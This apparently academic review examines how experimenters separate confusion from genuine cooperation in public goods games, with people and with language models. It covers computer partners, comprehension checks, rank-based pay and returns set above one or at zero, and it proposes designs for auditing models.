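In a comment on Houser and Kurzban's paper, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) object that equally confused people may behave differently with humans than with computers if they take cues from their partners. The subtraction is valid only if people learn from computers exactly as they do from humans, and Bayer and colleagues argue that no experiment can test this. They therefore treat Houser and Kurzban's conclusion that confusion explains all of the decline as an upper bound, and the 41% from their own black-box experiment as the lower bound.

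Houser and Kurzban expected the opposite error for the level of contributions. Knowing the computers' moves in advance may make the incentives easier to see. Confusion would then be less common with computers than with humans, and the 54% estimate would be too low.

People may also apply social norms to machines. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, participants cooperated about as often with a computer as with a human in a prisoner's dilemma, but defected 16% more often against a roulette wheel than against a human. The experimenters had told them nothing about how the computer chose. *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that people in groups of humans and AI agents responded to their partners' behaviour, not to whether the partners were human.

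The Lausanne computers chose at random, which makes them more like the roulette wheel, and 83% of participants still gave them something. This makes it less likely that norms explain most of the contributions. The Lausanne researchers add that a norm strong enough to be misapplied to computers could also be misapplied in a one-shot game with strangers. Similarly, they argue that people who doubt that their partners are computers may equally doubt that other partners are human. These replies weaken the claim that contributions to humans show deliberate concern, but they do not justify the subtraction, because someone who cooperates out of habit may still understand the payoffs.

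Katuščák and Miklánek (2020), in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, removed social motives while keeping all the players human. Participants played in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.75. Each participant stated how much they would give for each possible value of a number, and the researchers varied the source of that number.

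| The number a player responds to | Motives for responding that remain |
|---|---|
| The average the other members chose to give | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, residual factors |
| The average that three people outside the group chose, which the other members must also give | Conformity, inequality aversion, residual factors |
| The average a computer picked at random, which the other members must give | Inequality aversion, residual factors |
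| The average of three random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution | Residual factors |

Reciprocity here means answering kind intentions with kindness, conformity means following what other people do, and inequality aversion means trying to narrow gaps in earnings. The residual factors are mainly confusion and anchoring, where a person's answer shifts towards an irrelevant number.

Residual factors accounted for about two thirds of the tendency to give more when the number was higher, inequality aversion for a quarter, and conformity for a tenth. Reciprocity had almost no effect. All the earnings went to real people, so participants had no reason to wonder who would collect a computer's share. The experiment explains why contributions vary with others' contributions, but not why people give at all, since someone who always gives 5 tokens out of kindness does not add to that tendency.

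For a rough comparison, the average correlation between a player's entries and the partners' contributions in the Lausanne experiment was 0.60 with computers and 0.68 with humans. Nearly nine tenths of the pattern therefore remained without human partners, compared with two thirds here. Katuščák and Miklánek gave participants an on-screen calculator to explore the payoffs, which may have reduced confusion. Some people in Lausanne may also have treated the computers as if they had earnings worth equalising.

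### What "no one benefits" means to a language model

In experiments with human subjects, replacing the other players with computers changes who receives money. In most experiments on language models, nobody is paid in either case, and only the description of the partners changes. A model that contributes the same amount whether its partners are described as people or programs may have misunderstood the payoffs, or it may have recognised that the points are worthless to everyone.

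A program that plays a fixed list of moves, and whose earnings benefit no one, is the closest equivalent to the control condition in human experiments. Calling the partner "another AI agent" makes the control less clear, since that agent might be working for someone who benefits from its earnings.

Copies cause a different problem, because contributing to them can make sense even for a selfish player. Suppose a player expects a copy of itself to give $q$ more tokens whenever it gives one more. In a two-player game with an MPCR of 0.8, it expects to get back

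$$0.8(1+q)$$

which is more than the token it gave up if $q$ is above 0.25. With three copies and an MPCR of 0.4, $q$ has to be above 0.5. Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should count its own choice as evidence of what a copy will do. Still, a model that reasons this way is not confused about the payoffs, so contributions to copies cannot serve as a measure of confusion.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how models respond to being matched with themselves. In their first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, for 20 rounds with 10 points a round and an MPCR of 0.8. The prompt described the partner either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the model itself. Each model also received an instruction to prioritise collective welfare, an instruction to maximise its own payoff, or only the rules. Each combination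 of prompts ran for 100 games.

The second study reworded the prompts and stopped reminding the models of the partner's identity every round and asking for their reasoning. The table shows how many more points a model gave on average, in games where both players had the same goal, when the prompt said its partner was itself.

| Model | Collective goal, study 1 | Collective goal, study 2 | Rules only, study 1 | Rules only, study 2 | Selfish goal, study 1 | Selfish goal, study 2 |
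|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

Long and Teplica conclude that the effect of naming the model carried over to the second study in a slightly weaker form, but the averages suggest a less stable effect. With selfish goals, the increase of 2 to 3.3 points nearly vanished for GPT-4o, shrank for Sonnet 4 and became a small decrease for the other two models. Because the second study changed three things at once, it cannot show which of them mattered.

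In the first study, selfish models may have given more because they expected a copy of themselves to match their contributions. But this does not explain why models with a collective goal gave less, since contributing everything is best for the group no matter who the partner is. The models seldom mentioned playing themselves, although some noted that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities.

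In a third study, each model played 50 games under each prompt with three real copies of itself, which the prompt either identified as copies or called other AI agents. Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more to named copies when it had a collective goal, but showed no significant difference when it had a selfish one. Qwen3 gave named copies more with a selfish goal, Llama 4 gave them less, and GPT-4o showed no significant effect under any prompt. Since the real partners were the same in both conditions, the label must have caused these differences, at least initially. None of the three studies included human partners or fixed programs, so their results cannot be used in the subtraction. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

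### Why a model may disregard the description of its partners

A model usually cannot check who its partners are. Cotten and colleagues gave people sealed envelopes, and the Lausanne laboratory forbids deception, but experiments on models often involve false statements, as Long and Teplica's first two studies did. The history of play can also cast doubt on what the model was told about its partners. For example, a model told that it is playing a copy of itself may see the partner make moves it would not make.

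Some models may interpret the description as an attempt to influence them. In Long and Teplica's first study, Sonnet 4 occasionally treated the repeated rules as a hint from a human to reconsider its strategy. In one game, its output noted a seventh reminder and described the emphasis on competition as increasing. Such comments appeared in only a few dozen of 18,000 rounds, but they show that a model can treat a statement about its partner as an instruction.

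A model may also correctly repeat that its partners are programs but ignore this when it chooses a contribution, giving half its tokens by default. The word "program" might also lower a model's contributions because its training data includes texts in which people defect against computers, even if the model has no concern for anyone's earnings. The difference between the two conditions may therefore not measure concern for others, and the contributions that remain when the partners are programs may reflect defaults and instruction-following artifacts as well as confusion.

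A better test would vary the partner's identity separately from what happens to its earnings. The partner could be a person or a program, and the experimenter could either discard the partner's earnings or donate them to charity in each case. A model whose choices depend on who benefits should give more when the money goes to charity, whichever partner it has. The donations would have to be real, and the prompt would have to describe them equally clearly for both kinds of partner.

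The other parts of the human control are easier to reproduce. Scripted partners, which Huynh and colleagues used in their pool game, let an experimenter repeat the same contributions under every description. The prompt could also list all the partners' future moves, in place of the sealed envelope. This would show that the partners cannot respond, but it might also make the game easier to understand, as Houser and Kurzban suspected their announcements did. The experimenter would therefore need to show the same list when describing the partners as people who had already chosen.

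## Asking whether the player understands the game

With computer partners, an experimenter can detect confusion only indirectly, from tokens that a player has no social reason to give. A comprehension check is more direct, because the experimenter asks the player questions with known right answers. Most experiments on people include one, usually as a quiz before play. But the questions vary between experiments in what they test, which is one reason researchers disagree about how many people are confused.

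### What a check can ask

In the four-player game with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, a check could include any of these questions:

| What it tests | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | What happens to the tokens in the pot? | The experimenter multiplies them by 1.6 and splits the result equally among all four players |
| Payoff of a given outcome | You give 10 and the others give 30 between them. What do you earn? | 26 |
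| Selfish optimum | The others give 30 between them. How much should you give to earn the most? | 0, which earns 32 |
| Group optimum | How much should each player give for the group to earn the most? | 20, for a total of 128 |
| Current state | How many rounds are left, and what did the others give in the last one? | Depends on the game so far |
| Expected value of a plan | You will keep everything in the final round. If you give 10 now, there is a 60% chance that each of the others will give 10 in that round; otherwise they will give nothing. Does giving 10 now pay? | Yes, by 1.2 tokens on average |

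A player can know the rules and calculate every payoff correctly but still get the selfish optimum wrong. If all four players give 20 tokens, each earns 32, and if nobody gives anything, each earns 20. Someone who compares these two outcomes may wrongly conclude that giving is profitable. The comparison changes everyone's contribution at once, but a player controls only their own. If the other three give 30 tokens in total regardless of what the player does, the player earns 20 by giving everything, 26 by giving half and 32 by giving nothing.

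A player can look selfish because it misunderstands the payoffs. A player who notices that each contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to the contributor may think that contributing destroys value, forgetting that the other three players also receive 0.4 each. This player might be happy to help the group but sees no way to do so. It would pass a comprehension check that covers only which contribution maximizes the player's own payoff, and its contribution of zero would then look like strategic free-riding.

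Questions about the current state matter most in repeated games. In the institution game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, for example, an agent that lost count of the members would get its own MPCR wrong. Planning is even harder, because the player has to predict how others will respond and weigh a sure loss now against an uncertain gain later. In the example above, a player who gives 10 tokens loses 6 now and gains 12 in the final round if the others respond, so giving raises the player's expected payoff only if the chance that they respond is above one half.

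### The dispute over trained players

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to clear up players' confusion before measuring how they played. Players answered ten control questions with feedback and could not start until they had got them right. The researchers then asked them how much they should contribute to maximise their own benefit in a one-shot game if the others had given 30. The correct answer is zero, and only 2.5% of the players in one experiment and 4% in the other misunderstood the game by this measure.

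Wang and colleagues also compared how people played with human and computer partners. Players gave significantly more to humans, and the mix of conditional cooperators, free riders and other types also differed significantly. The researchers concluded that social preferences matter more than confusion when people play with each other, and suggested that those who gave to computers were mainly following social norms.

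Strømland and colleagues objected that the result depended on the question. In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues had also asked whether the amount that maximises a player's earnings in a single round would "depend on what the other people in their group contribute". They took this question from the earlier study of computer partners by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West. The correct answer is no, but 74% of players got it wrong, even though all of them had passed the quiz.

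The question used by Wang and colleagues tests whether a player can find the best choice in one case, while the older question tests whether the player understands that contributing nothing is dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others contribute. Strømland and colleagues add that the older question can also catch players who wrongly think their choice will influence what others give in the same round. Such players could still answer the question from Wang and colleagues correctly, since it fixes the others' contributions in advance.

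Anyone who fully understands the game should answer both questions correctly, as Strømland and colleagues argue. But the 74% figure may overstate the confusion that affects how people play. A player's earnings depend on what the others give, and someone reading quickly might think the question is about that. The wording is also abstract, and someone who would give zero in each concrete case might not have noticed the general rule.

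Wang and colleagues argued that the older question had little to do with misunderstanding the game, and reported that people's answers to it were not significantly correlated with their behaviour type. Strømland and colleagues replied that 72 players were too few to show this. If 74% answered wrongly, the experiment compares about 53 people who answered wrongly with 19 who answered correctly. Groups of that size allow reliable detection of only a very large difference, for example around 37 percentage points in the share of conditional cooperators.

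In *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024), Wang and colleagues argued that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. This is good advice for future experiments, but it does not settle how much confusion there was in earlier ones, where players had less training.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, criticised the design of Wang and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues credited their ten questions and feedback for the low level of confusion, but they had no baseline group with fewer questions and less feedback, so nobody can tell whether the training reduced confusion or these players would have done well anyway. Fosgaard and Wengström also pointed out that players still gave substantial amounts to computers, and asked for measures of whether players understand both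 what is best for themselves and what is best for the group. Wang and colleagues maintained their position in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024).

Some indirect evidence suggests that the training worked. In the experiment by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, half of the participants cooperated conditionally with computers. *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2025) reports a share of 15 to 25% among the trained players. The two experiments used different participants, so this comparison cannot replace the missing baseline. If norms do not explain all of the remaining giving to computers, more than 4% of the trained players were probably still confused.

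### A test that covers both sides

The two-sided measure that Fosgaard and Wengström had in mind comes from an online experiment with Danes aged 18 to 80, reported in *Cooperation, Framing and Political Attitudes* (Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, 2017). Participants played in groups of four with 50 kroner each. The experimenters doubled the pot before sharing it out, so the MPCR was 0.5. Everyone first had to calculate their earnings in several scenarios, with an on-screen calculator to help.

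After the games, participants answered six questions and earned 5 kroner for each correct answer. In three of them, participants had to say how much an imaginary person who cares only about their own payoff would give if the others gave 0, 25 or 50 kroner on average. The other three were the same, except that the person cares only about the other players' payoffs. The correct answers are 0 for the selfish person and 50 for the selfless one, whatever the others give.

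The questions are about imaginary people, so participants do not have to reveal or defend their own motives. The pattern of errors also shows what someone has misunderstood. A participant who thinks that matching the others is always best would answer 0, 25 and 50 to both sets of questions and get two of the six right. A participant who answers 0 to every question understands how to be selfish but does not understand how to help.

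Strømland and colleagues report that about 40% of 2,042 participants gave wrong answers to a question similar to the one Wang and colleagues used, at least ten times the share that Wang and colleagues found. Better training could explain the lower share in Wang and colleagues' study, but so could the different participants and the move from a laboratory to the internet. Strømland and colleagues also found that the mix of behaviour types differed substantially between participants who were confused and those who were not.

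The Danish experiment also shows that confusion can vary between two versions of the same game. Some participants started with 50 kroner and decided how much to give to the pot. Others found the money already in the pot and decided how much to take out. The payoffs were identical. *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments* (Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, 2017) reports that the framing changed how many people misunderstood the incentives. It also changed participants' cooperation preferences, but this effect was no longer significant once the researchers excluded the people who had misunderstood.

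Confusion is a simpler explanation than social preferences for the difference between the taking and giving versions, but an experimenter who saw only the contributions might have concluded that the two versions bring out different preferences. Removing the people who misunderstood also shrinks the sample, which makes any effect harder to detect. The people who remain may also differ between the two versions, because the framing influenced who misunderstood.

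### Passing a check and still behaving oddly

In an experiment in Munich, 93 students played in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5. For 45 of them, the instructions included an extra paragraph explaining that a player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do, and that the group earns the most if everyone gives everything. In a one-off decision, these students gave 8.0 tokens on average, compared with 9.2 among those who read the standard instructions. Conditional cooperators made up 67% of the informed students and 60% of the rest. Neither difference was significant, and the experimenters concluded that confusion about the best strategy was unlikely to explain cooperation.

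The experiment was too small to support such a strong conclusion. It could reliably detect only a fall of at least 3.8 tokens in one-off contributions, or about 41% of what the uninformed students gave. The extra paragraph also may not have improved anyone's understanding. Students who read it answered 81% of the control questions correctly, compared with 75% for the others, which was not a significant difference. If the explanation left people about as confused as before, one would not expect their contributions to change.

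Katuščák and Miklánek found odd behaviour even among people whose understanding they had checked carefully. Their participants played in pairs, had a table of every possible payoff, and took a quiz that the experimenters reviewed with each person. One group then stated how much they would give for each value of a random number unrelated to their partner's contribution. Giving could still help the partner, but participants had no reason to give more when the number was higher, as 28.6% of the group did.

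People in another group could instead name one fixed contribution, or a range from which to draw a random one. Only 4.6% of them gave more when the number was higher, slightly below the 5.4% expected if everyone answered at random. Katuščák and Miklánek conclude that many people had been responding to what the experimenter seemed to want. A form with eleven blanks suggests that the number should matter. When the number was the partner's real contribution, the extra options cut the share of conditional cooperators from 65.0% to 39.7%. Part of this drop may be due to laziness, since choosing a fixed amount meant filling in one ticket instead of eleven.

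A comprehension check would not have identified these people, because they may have understood the payoffs. Similarly, a language model that has to state a contribution for every possible average contribution may vary its answers because the format seems to call for it. The variation would then result from instruction-following rather than confusion.

Asking people whether they understood a game is easier than testing them on its payoffs, but much less informative. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants reported not having fully understood the task. Yet when Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked people directly about the payoffs, most showed confusion. People who misunderstand a game often don't know it. The researchers who reported the 2.8% figure also noted that contributions were not spread evenly over the possible range, as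 random choices would have been. But confused players may pick the middle of the range, or copy what they expect others to do, rather than choose at random.

### Auditing a language model

Researchers tested whether language models understood the games they were playing well before the current generation of agents. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and used separate prompts to test whether the models understood the rules and could read the history of play.

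Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, built a fuller audit around a game about an AI development race. In each round, two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe pays more in that round whatever the rival does: 2.4 instead of 1.0 against a Safe rival, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. It also moves the company forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front then wins a prize of 100, which tied companies split. But a winner can lose everything it has earned, with a probability equal to a maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90%, times the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe.

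An agent can know these rules and still play badly. Suppose the maximum risk is 60%, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A company that also always chooses Safe earns 59, including half the prize. Choosing Unsafe once would raise its expected payoff to 103, because it would win the whole prize with a 6.7% risk of losing everything. Choosing Unsafe in all nine rounds would lower its expected payoff to 49. An agent may therefore look cautious or reckless only because it cannot make this calculation.

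The audit by Pham and colleagues has four levels. They first confirm that the software applies the rules correctly (mechanical validity). They then test whether the agent can recall the rules, work out the current state, update it after a move and calculate the final result (task validity). The third level, representation robustness, requires the agent's choices to stay the same when the wording or labels change but the game does not. The researchers compare the agent's sequences of choices with those of people only after these tests.

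They put 41 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, in several versions, and collected 685 answers.

| What the question asked for | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A rule of the game | 97.4% |
| The payoff from one round | 100.0% |
| The final result of a race | 53.3% |
| The current state, reconstructed from the history | 37.0% |
| The new state after a move | 22.2% |
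| An expected payoff | 16.7% |

This model would have scored almost perfectly on a typical quiz about rules and simple payoffs, but it had trouble keeping track of a changing game. Showing it a calculator's output raised overall accuracy from 52.1% to 75.6%, so arithmetic was part of the problem. About a quarter of its answers were still wrong, however.

The researchers scored the format of each answer separately from its content. The model used the required one-line format in only 32.1% of its responses, but the researchers could recover an answer from every response. A program that accepted only that format would have marked about two thirds of the answers wrong for reasons unrelated to the game.

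Pham and colleagues also tested whether correct arithmetic would change how the model played. In 30 of 60 races, the prompt included a "decision card" that listed the immediate payoff, progress and added risk for each combination of the two players' moves. The model chose Unsafe in 52.0% of decisions without the card (95% confidence interval 48.0 to 55.9%) and in 60.8% with it (51.2 to 67.9%). The intervals overlap, and the researchers do not claim to have confirmed that the card caused the difference.

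Average payoffs were almost the same with the card (42.21) as without it (42.77), so the effect, if real, does not show that a better-informed model played better. The card covered only the current round, in which Unsafe always has the higher payoff, and left the model to work out the consequences for the end of the race. It may simply have drawn the model's attention to the immediate gain. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, and most of the difference appeared later, after earlier moves had made the races diverge.

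A failed check also makes a model's choices weaker evidence of strategy. When Pham and colleagues replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the game in different stories, the model updated the game state correctly only 12.5% of the time. Its choices varied between some of the stories, but the researchers did not interpret this as strategy because the model had not shown that it could follow the game.

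Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024, so its errors are weak evidence of what the best models can do in late 2026. Pham and colleagues had seven newer models play the race, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini-3-Flash, but did not ask them the audit questions. Their rates of Unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5-nano's low rate could mean that it was avoiding risk or that it overlooked how much a single Unsafe choice could earn.

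Few checks exist for newer models. Huynh and colleagues asked their models about rules and values in the pool game, and there are separate skill tests for a game about sharing a fishing ground. Frontier models can very likely do the arithmetic in the race when asked, but a short quiz would not show whether they do it before each move and keep track of the state over a long game.

### Why one correct answer is not enough

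A language model may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. In the audit by Pham and colleagues, 12 of the 41 pairs of paraphrased questions produced different answers. Only three of those 12 pairs had one right answer and one wrong answer, and all three were about the state or the final result. Reversing the order of the answer options made no difference in any of the seven pairs tested.

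*Measured or Real?* (2026) examined the problem on a larger scale by giving 2,365 easy multiple-choice science questions to 15 models. Each model saw every question in 32 formats, which differed in wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. The researchers estimated how reliably results from a single format show which questions are hard for a model. Reliability is roughly the correlation between a model's results in one format and another, so 1 would mean the format made no difference. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.65.

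If one format has a reliability of 0.65, the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements gives a reliability of about 0.90 for five formats. This is a rough guide to how many versions of a comprehension question an experimenter might need, although questions about a game could behave differently from science questions. The study reports these figures only for models with up to about 7 billion parameters, and stronger models may be more consistent.

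Even small error rates add up in a repeated game. If an agent reads the state correctly 97% of the time, and its errors in different rounds are independent, it will get through ten rounds without a misreading in only 74% of games. One misreading can also affect the rest of the game, because partners respond to the resulting move. An experimenter who asks one question before the first round would most likely get a correct answer and expect no errors.

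A model may also answer correctly from memory, since textbooks and papers describe free-riding as the selfish choice in a public goods game. Changing the numbers is a simple safeguard. With four players and a multiplier of 5, each contributed token returns 1.25 tokens to the contributor, so the selfish optimum is to give all 20. A model that still answers zero has recognised the familiar game but missed that the payoffs changed.

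### Whether asking changes how the player plays

A quiz can change the behaviour it is supposed to help explain. A player who has just worked out the selfish optimum may give less than they otherwise would, either because they now understand the game or because they took the question as a hint that the point is to earn the most. The Danish researchers avoided this by asking their questions after the games. But people may have learned something by playing, although they got no feedback between games.

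Asking a language model questions during a game can also improve its play. Pham and colleagues cite work on repeated games in which models coordinated better and scored higher when they had to predict their partner's move before choosing their own. Results from a game that includes such questions may therefore not show how the model plays without them.

With a language model, the experimenter can avoid this by asking in a separate call. The program copies everything the agent has seen up to, say, the seventh round, adds a question about the current state, records the answer and deletes the copy. The original game continues unaffected. The experimenter can repeat this before every move and with several wordings, which is impossible with people. If the agent keeps notes, the copy must include them, and nothing from the copy may be added to the original notes. Pham and colleagues studied moves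 in a similar way, by returning the model to a recorded position and asking it to choose again, without letting the new choice affect later rounds.

Asking the questions in separate calls keeps them from influencing play, but it shows only what a model can work out when asked. The model may not think about the selfish optimum when asked only for a contribution. Suppose it answers "zero" in every copy of the game but gives 10 tokens in the original. It may be failing to use what it knows, giving out of concern for the others, or following a hint in the prompt. A third version, with the questions left in, would help narrow this down. If contributions drop to zero there, the model probably wasn't using the answer before, or it took the questions as an instruction to maximise its earnings. Asking about the group optimum just as often would make the second explanation less likely.

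## Changing the payoffs so that contributing helps no one

A model that works out the selfish optimum when asked may still give 10 tokens when it plays. Further questions are unlikely to show why, but changing the payoffs might, if the rival explanations predict different choices in the new game. The most useful change is to make contributing lower the player's own payoff and benefit nobody, because a selfish player and one who cares about others should then both give nothing.

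The table shows what different players should do in a single round of four versions of the game.

| Version of the game | Selfish, understands the payoffs | Cares about others, understands the payoffs | Confused, or contributes by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game, MPCR below 1 | Gives nothing | May give a lot | Gives some amount |
| Pay depends on rank in the group | Gives nothing | Has little reason to give | Gives about as much as before |
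| MPCR above 1 | Gives everything | Gives everything | Gives about as much as before |
| The pot returns nothing | Gives nothing | Gives nothing | Gives about as much as before |

### Paying people by rank

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried the second version with 120 economics students. They played ten rounds in groups of five, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. Each student had 60 tokens a round, worth one cent each, and the MPCR was 0.5.

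Forty of the students received their earnings in the usual way. Another 40 received prizes based on how their earnings ranked within their group: 95 cents for the highest, then 87, 80, 73 and 65, with tied players splitting the prizes. Giving nothing is still the best strategy under rank pay, since players who give less always earn more than those who give more. But the prizes add up to four dollars whatever the players do, so the group can't gain by cooperating.

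Suppose three of the five players give everything and the other two give nothing. In the ordinary game, the three contributors earn 90 cents each, more than the 60 cents everyone earns if nobody gives. Under rank pay, they share the three lowest prizes and get about 73 cents each, less than the 80 cents everyone gets if nobody gives.

Learning their rank might change how students behave even if no money depends on it, so Andreoni told a third group of 40 students their rank but paid them in the usual way.

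| Condition | Contributed, round 1 | Contributed, round 10 | Contributed, average | Share of players giving nothing, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 56.0% | 26.5% | 44.1% | 27.8% |
| Ordinary pay, rank shown | 45.8% | 9.0% | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| Rank pay | 32.7% | 5.4% | 12.6% | 74.5% |

Andreoni counted people who still gave something under rank pay as confused. More people gave when they saw their rank but received ordinary pay, and Andreoni counted these extra contributors as kind. Even more gave in the ordinary game. This further increase could reflect either kindness or confusion, because showing people their rank may discourage kindness or clear up confusion. On average over the ten rounds, 43% of the cooperation in the ordinary game was kindness, 33% was confusion and 23% could have been either. Andreoni summarised this as about half kindness and half confusion.

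This split is based on how many people gave. Repeating the calculation with average contributions attributes 23% of the tokens to kindness and 28% to confusion, and leaves 48% unresolved. Showing people their rank reduced the amounts they gave much more than it reduced the number of givers, which Andreoni called a puzzle. Measured in tokens, kindness could therefore account for anywhere from about a quarter to nearly three quarters of contributions.

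Rank pay may overstate confusion, because it adds a layer of rules and doesn't fully rule out kindness. In the ordinary game, each cent a student gives up by contributing adds four cents to the others' earnings. Under rank pay it adds only one cent, but a very generous person could still choose to contribute. One student gave nothing for half the game and then gave everything, explaining that this would "give others a chance", and Andreoni's method counts that student as confused.

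This method may also understate confusion. Some people might contribute under ordinary pay because they wrongly compare everyone giving with nobody giving. Under rank pay, both cases pay 80 cents, so the same mistake would no longer lead them to contribute.

Houser and Kurzban, who used computer partners, agree with Andreoni that confusion accounts for about half of cooperation, but they disagree with him about why cooperation declines. In Andreoni's data, confusion accounted for 81% of cooperation in the first round, 27% in the fifth and 14% in the tenth. The number of contributors in the ordinary game hardly changed over the first few rounds, so kindness seemed to be replacing confusion. Andreoni suggests that people tried to cooperate once they understood the game, and gave up when others did not cooperate.

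That account describes how individuals changed, but its evidence comes from comparing three separate groups of 40 people. These samples are small enough that the share that could be either kindness or confusion was estimated at −13% in the first round. After the last round, all but two students in each condition could say which choice would earn the most in two example situations. This fits with confusion having mostly faded, although questions about particular cases are easier than questions about the general rule.

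An evaluator could easily give AI agents the same three conditions. The middle condition would matter more than it did for people, because a language model may treat any mention of rank as an instruction to compete.

### Raising the return above one, or cutting it to zero

Public goods experiments normally use a multiplier smaller than the number of players, as *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions in the one-shot public goods game* notes. If the multiplier is larger than that, the marginal per capita return (MPCR) exceeds 1 and the dilemma disappears, so selfish and generous players should both give everything.

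The exception is a player who wants to beat the others. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 5. If all four give everything, each earns 100. If one gives nothing while the rest give everything, that player earns 95 and the others earn 75 each. The player who holds back therefore loses 5 tokens, while each of the others loses 25. Unless a player is acting out of spite, giving less than everything suggests that they have misunderstood the game or are following a habit.

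In the games with an MPCR above 1 that Burton-Chellew and West analysed, people contributed less than everything, even though contributing everything would have earned them the most. Confusion evidently does not always make people look more cooperative. A player who picks a number near the middle gives too much when the MPCR is below 1 and too little when it is above 1. Experimenters can detect this by comparing the two cases, and with choices at many different returns they can estimate preferences and errors together.

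Changing the return without changing the best choice is less informative. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, doubling the marginal per-capita return from 0.4 to 0.8 changed people's average contribution by −0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). A selfish player should give nothing at either return, and a conditional cooperator who expects others to give the same amount at both has no reason to change. So a language model that contributes the same amount at both returns is behaving much as these people did and is not necessarily confused.

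A return of zero is a much stronger test. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) included it in GAMA-Bench, an early benchmark of eight games for language models. In the public goods game, ten copies of a model played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each, and the prompt told each copy to maximise its own tokens. The multiplier was normally 2, but the researchers also tried 0, 0.5, 1 and 4. At a multiplier of 0, contributed tokens disappear.

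OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave similar amounts at every multiplier, including zero. Huang and colleagues concluded that it did not understand the rules. This is reasonable, because a player explicitly told to maximise its tokens has no reason to throw them away. However, rewording the prompt clearly changed the model's behaviour, even though the payoffs stayed the same. On a scale where 100 means never contributing, it scored between 24 and 50 across five wordings.

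The flat response was not typical of the models tested. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 100 at every multiplier, so it never contributed. Llama-3.1-70B scored about 95 when the multiplier was 1 or lower, 93 at 2 and 83 at 4, so it contributed more when contributions benefited the group more.

Gemini's perfect score does not prove that it understood the game either. With ten players, contributing nothing is the selfish optimum at every multiplier below 10, and Huang and colleagues did not go above 4. A model that had memorised "contribute nothing" as the answer to public goods games would therefore also have scored 100. A multiplier of 12 would have revealed the memorisation, because the selfish optimum would then be to contribute everything.

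Huang and colleagues also placed nine GPT-3.5 agents beside a player who never contributed. The agents' contributions rose, which the researchers describe as compensating for the free-rider. But GPT-3.5's contributions also rose over the rounds in the ordinary game, with no free-rider present, so the free-rider may not have caused the increase. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so we can't infer much about current models from either finding.

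### A pool that is not always worth filling

The most thorough test of this kind on recent models is the pool game of Huynh and colleagues. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and the money in the pool is gone for good. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, all the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, there is a probability $p$ that a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining money. A player who has paid $x$ units in total therefore expects to keep

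$$\begin{cases} 40 - x & \text{if the pool reaches 120} \\ (1-p)(40-x) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. If everyone pays this share, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays anything, each expects to keep $40(1-p)$, which also equals 20 when $p$ is one half. The group does best on average by paying nothing when $p$ is below one half, and by paying exactly 120 when $p$ is above it.

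The pivot is also the point where selfish players can sustain a full pool. A player who pays nothing expects at least $40(1-p)$ whatever the others do, so nobody who cares only about average earnings should pay more than $40p$. At a risk of 40%, that limit is 16 units, and six players paying 16 each would collect only 96. At 90%, the limit is 36 units, so selfish players could agree to pay 20. Contributions at high risk are therefore little evidence of generosity. Everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium at high risk, because one player can add at most 40 units, too few to fill the pool.

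These calculations assume that players care only about average payoffs. A cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. Huynh and colleagues calculate that this preference requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least 0.85, which is strong but not absurd. Someone with a coefficient of 0 is indifferent to risk, and someone with a coefficient of 1 would be equally willing to accept or refuse a coin flip that either doubles or halves their money.

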